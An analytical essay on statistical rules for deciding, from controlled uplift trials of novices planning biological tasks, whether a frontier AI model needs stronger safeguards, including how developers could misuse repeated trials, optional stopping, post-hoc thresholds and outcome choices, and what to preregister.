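The significance rule has no fixed equivalent, since it compares the uplift with zero and ignores the line.

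A developer that waits to add safeguards until the whole interval is above the line, and keeps the model on sale in the meantime, acts as if needless safeguards were 39 times as bad as an unprotected dangerous model. Few developers would say they believe that. The upper-bound rule is much easier to defend, although a developer that adopts it should be willing to justify a figure of 39 instead of, say, 10 or 200.

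The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the values behind an actual decision. Anthropic added the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70. If "±" is a standard deviation, the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 was about 1% for Sonnet 4 and 30% for Opus 4. Adding the safeguards only to Opus 4 then makes sense if a missed crossing is between about 2 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If "±" is half the width of a 95% interval, Sonnet 4's chance was about 5% and the range narrows to between 2 and 20. This suggests that Anthropic's decisions were consistent with ordinary caution, but it doesn't measure the company's values, because Anthropic had other evidence about both models. OpenAI also considers missed crossings worse than false alarms but gives no ratio. Publishing one would let outsiders check whether its decisions match that view.

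### How each rule goes wrong

A small trial can easily miss a large uplift under the significance rule but is much less likely to under the upper-bound rule. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 20% succeed with it. A trial with ten people per group would find no significant difference about 93% of the time. Under the upper-bound rule, with the threshold set at a doubling of the success rate, the same trial would clear the model at most about 1% of the time.

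The expected-loss rule also gives a developer little to gain from running a weak trial, because a null result from one barely changes the probability of a crossing. If that probability was 10% beforehand, a null result lowers it to 8.6% when the trial has 20% power and to 2.3% when it has 80% power. A developer that considers a missed crossing 20 times as bad as a false alarm should apply safeguards when the probability is above 4.8%, so only the null result from the stronger trial would justify leaving them off.

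The weak point of the expected-loss rule is that its answer depends on the prior. In the Active Site trial, four people completed the core sequence with the models and five without. With no prior expectation, that result implies about a 6% chance that the models more than doubled the success rate. A sceptic who was 95% sure before the trial that the ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them lay between 0.56 and 1.8 would now put that chance at 0.3%. Someone who started from the outside forecasters' median ratio of 2.25, with a range from about 1 to 5, would put it at 28%. (The widths of both ranges are invented.) With so few successes, a developer could get almost any answer by choosing the prior after the trial, so it should fix the prior beforehand or publish the result under several priors.

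A poorly run trial makes the upper-bound rule easier to pass. If a model multiplies success by 2.5 for people who use it, but half the group never opens it, the group's ratio is 1.75. A large enough trial would then show convincingly that the group's success less than doubled. The trial should therefore require a minimum amount of use, or at least report the result separately for people who used the model properly. That comparison has its own bias, because those people may also be more capable.

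A developer that uses the point estimate can repeat the trial and publish the lowest result. With a trial as precise as Anthropic's seems to have been, a model with a true ratio of 3.5 would still score below the 2.8 threshold about 13% of the time. Across three such trials, the chance of at least one score below 2.8 would be 34%.

The middle-zone rule fails when it sets no end date for further testing. More testing also exposes more people to dangerous information. OpenAI kept its 2024 sample small partly to limit this exposure, and noted that the number of people exposed would grow as other developers ran similar studies.

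A developer can also test more by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they are favorable. Suppose it recruits people in five equal batches, recalculates the 95% interval after each batch, and stops as soon as the upper end falls below the line. A model whose uplift is exactly at the line would then have about a 7% chance of being cleared, instead of 2.5% with a single check. Medical trials avoid this by using wider intervals for the early checks.

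### Choosing the line or the outcome afterwards

Any rule that uses a line fails if the developer draws the line after seeing the results. In RAND's trial, with the line at one point, the upper-bound rule would have cleared the two chatbots when their results were combined, because the combined interval ended at 0.8. It wouldn't have cleared LLM A alone, whose interval ran to 2.0 partly because only four teams used it. A developer could therefore get a model cleared by averaging its results with those of a weaker one.

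The choice of outcome gives an analyst just as much freedom to reach a preferred conclusion. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than internet-only teams on viability, half a point lower on biological feasibility and 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues had a good reason to use viability as their main measure, since an attack must be both biologically and operationally feasible.

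OpenAI had a similar choice when it counted high scores. It treated 8 out of 10 as a cause for concern, although in principle only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the step. It also tried cut-offs of 7, 9 and 10. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results to 8, but on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful analysis. OpenAI described all of these in its appendix, which is the right approach when the choice isn't obvious.

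A developer can also abandon a threshold after a model crosses it. In 2025, Anthropic set a threshold on a virology test at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed it and still got the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic considered the test saturated because the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also beaten the experts. That may well be correct, since a test that every model passes can't show which of them is dangerous. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the test has become too easy or the models have become dangerous. A developer should say in advance what it will do if a model passes, including whether one test is enough.

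### Testing one model after another

Error rates usually describe a single trial, but developers release several models a year, and Anthropic alone has run several controlled planning trials. If a developer tests ten models under the upper-bound rule, and each has an uplift exactly at the threshold, there is a 22% chance that at least one will be cleared. The same applies across companies. An attacker needs only one unprotected model and can search for whichever one was cleared.

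Developers could correct for this much as OpenAI corrected for its 50 comparisons, but for missed crossings instead of false alarms. To keep the total risk of a missed crossing across ten models at 2.5%, each trial would have to use a 0.25% limit. Each trial would then need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model. It's hard to say whether the 2.5% limit should cover one developer's models or the whole industry's, and no developer can enforce an industry-wide limit alone.

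False alarms add up too, and a false alarm about one model can affect later releases if the developer uses that model as the standard for them, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.

The opposite danger is that a developer judges each trial without considering the earlier ones. Suppose it tests three models in a row and each trial repeats the invented result, with 5 successes in 100 without the model and 10 in 100 with it. Under the significance rule, the developer clears all three models because no single trial found significant uplift. But across the three trials, 15 of 300 people succeeded without a model and 30 of 300 with one. The p-value for the combined result is about 0.015, which is good evidence that the developer's models help novices.

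Trials can be combined only if their tasks and participants are similar enough, which is one reason to keep part of the design the same from year to year. Another is that doing so helps counter what Anthropic has called a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

### What to settle before the trial

Most of these problems can be remedied by making the choices in public before anyone knows which answer they favour. Active Site did much of this. It registered the trial before participants started, and a detailed analysis plan before anyone on the analysis team knew who had used the models. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with numbers from a public source of randomness, at times fixed in advance, so nobody could redraw the groups unnoticed.

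Active Site changed its plans after registering the trial. When few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better. On the second day, they let people move on from the pipetting task with a less precise result, because so few were passing. Both changes were sensible, and readers can see when they happened. But Active Site didn't register a smallest uplift of concern or what to do if the interval included it. A trial that informs a release decision should register both, along with the value of L/C if the developer uses the expected-loss rule.

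Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the threshold, because a higher one could save the developer a lot of money. Two funders of the Active Site trial had representatives on its advisory board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of major AI developers. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. That arrangement seems reasonable for choosing tasks, where developers have useful knowledge, but less so for choosing the threshold.

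The developer should also choose a single main outcome in advance. It has to matter to an attacker, which favours the completion rate for the whole sequence over an average score. But few people complete the sequence, so the trial needs to be much larger.

That makes a required precision just as important as the outcome. The developer could commit in advance to treating a trial as a clearance only if the upper end of the 95% interval is no more than k times the estimate. If a share p of each group succeeds, the number of people needed per group is roughly:

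n = [2(1 − p) / p] × (1.96 / ln k)²

In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the interval was 3.3 times the estimate. At the trial's success rate of 6.6%, reducing that ratio to 2 would take about 225 people per group, and reducing it to 1.5 would take about 660.

Fixing the number of participants in advance requires guessing the success rate, and Active Site's guess was nearly three times too high. An alternative from medicine is to fix the number of successes and recruit until the trial reaches it. When successes are rare, bringing the interval's upper end down to twice the estimate takes about 32 successes across both groups, whatever the success rate. Active Site had nine. Such a trial would run longer for harder tasks, so the developer would also need to register a final date and keep the safeguards on if the trial hadn't reached its target by then.
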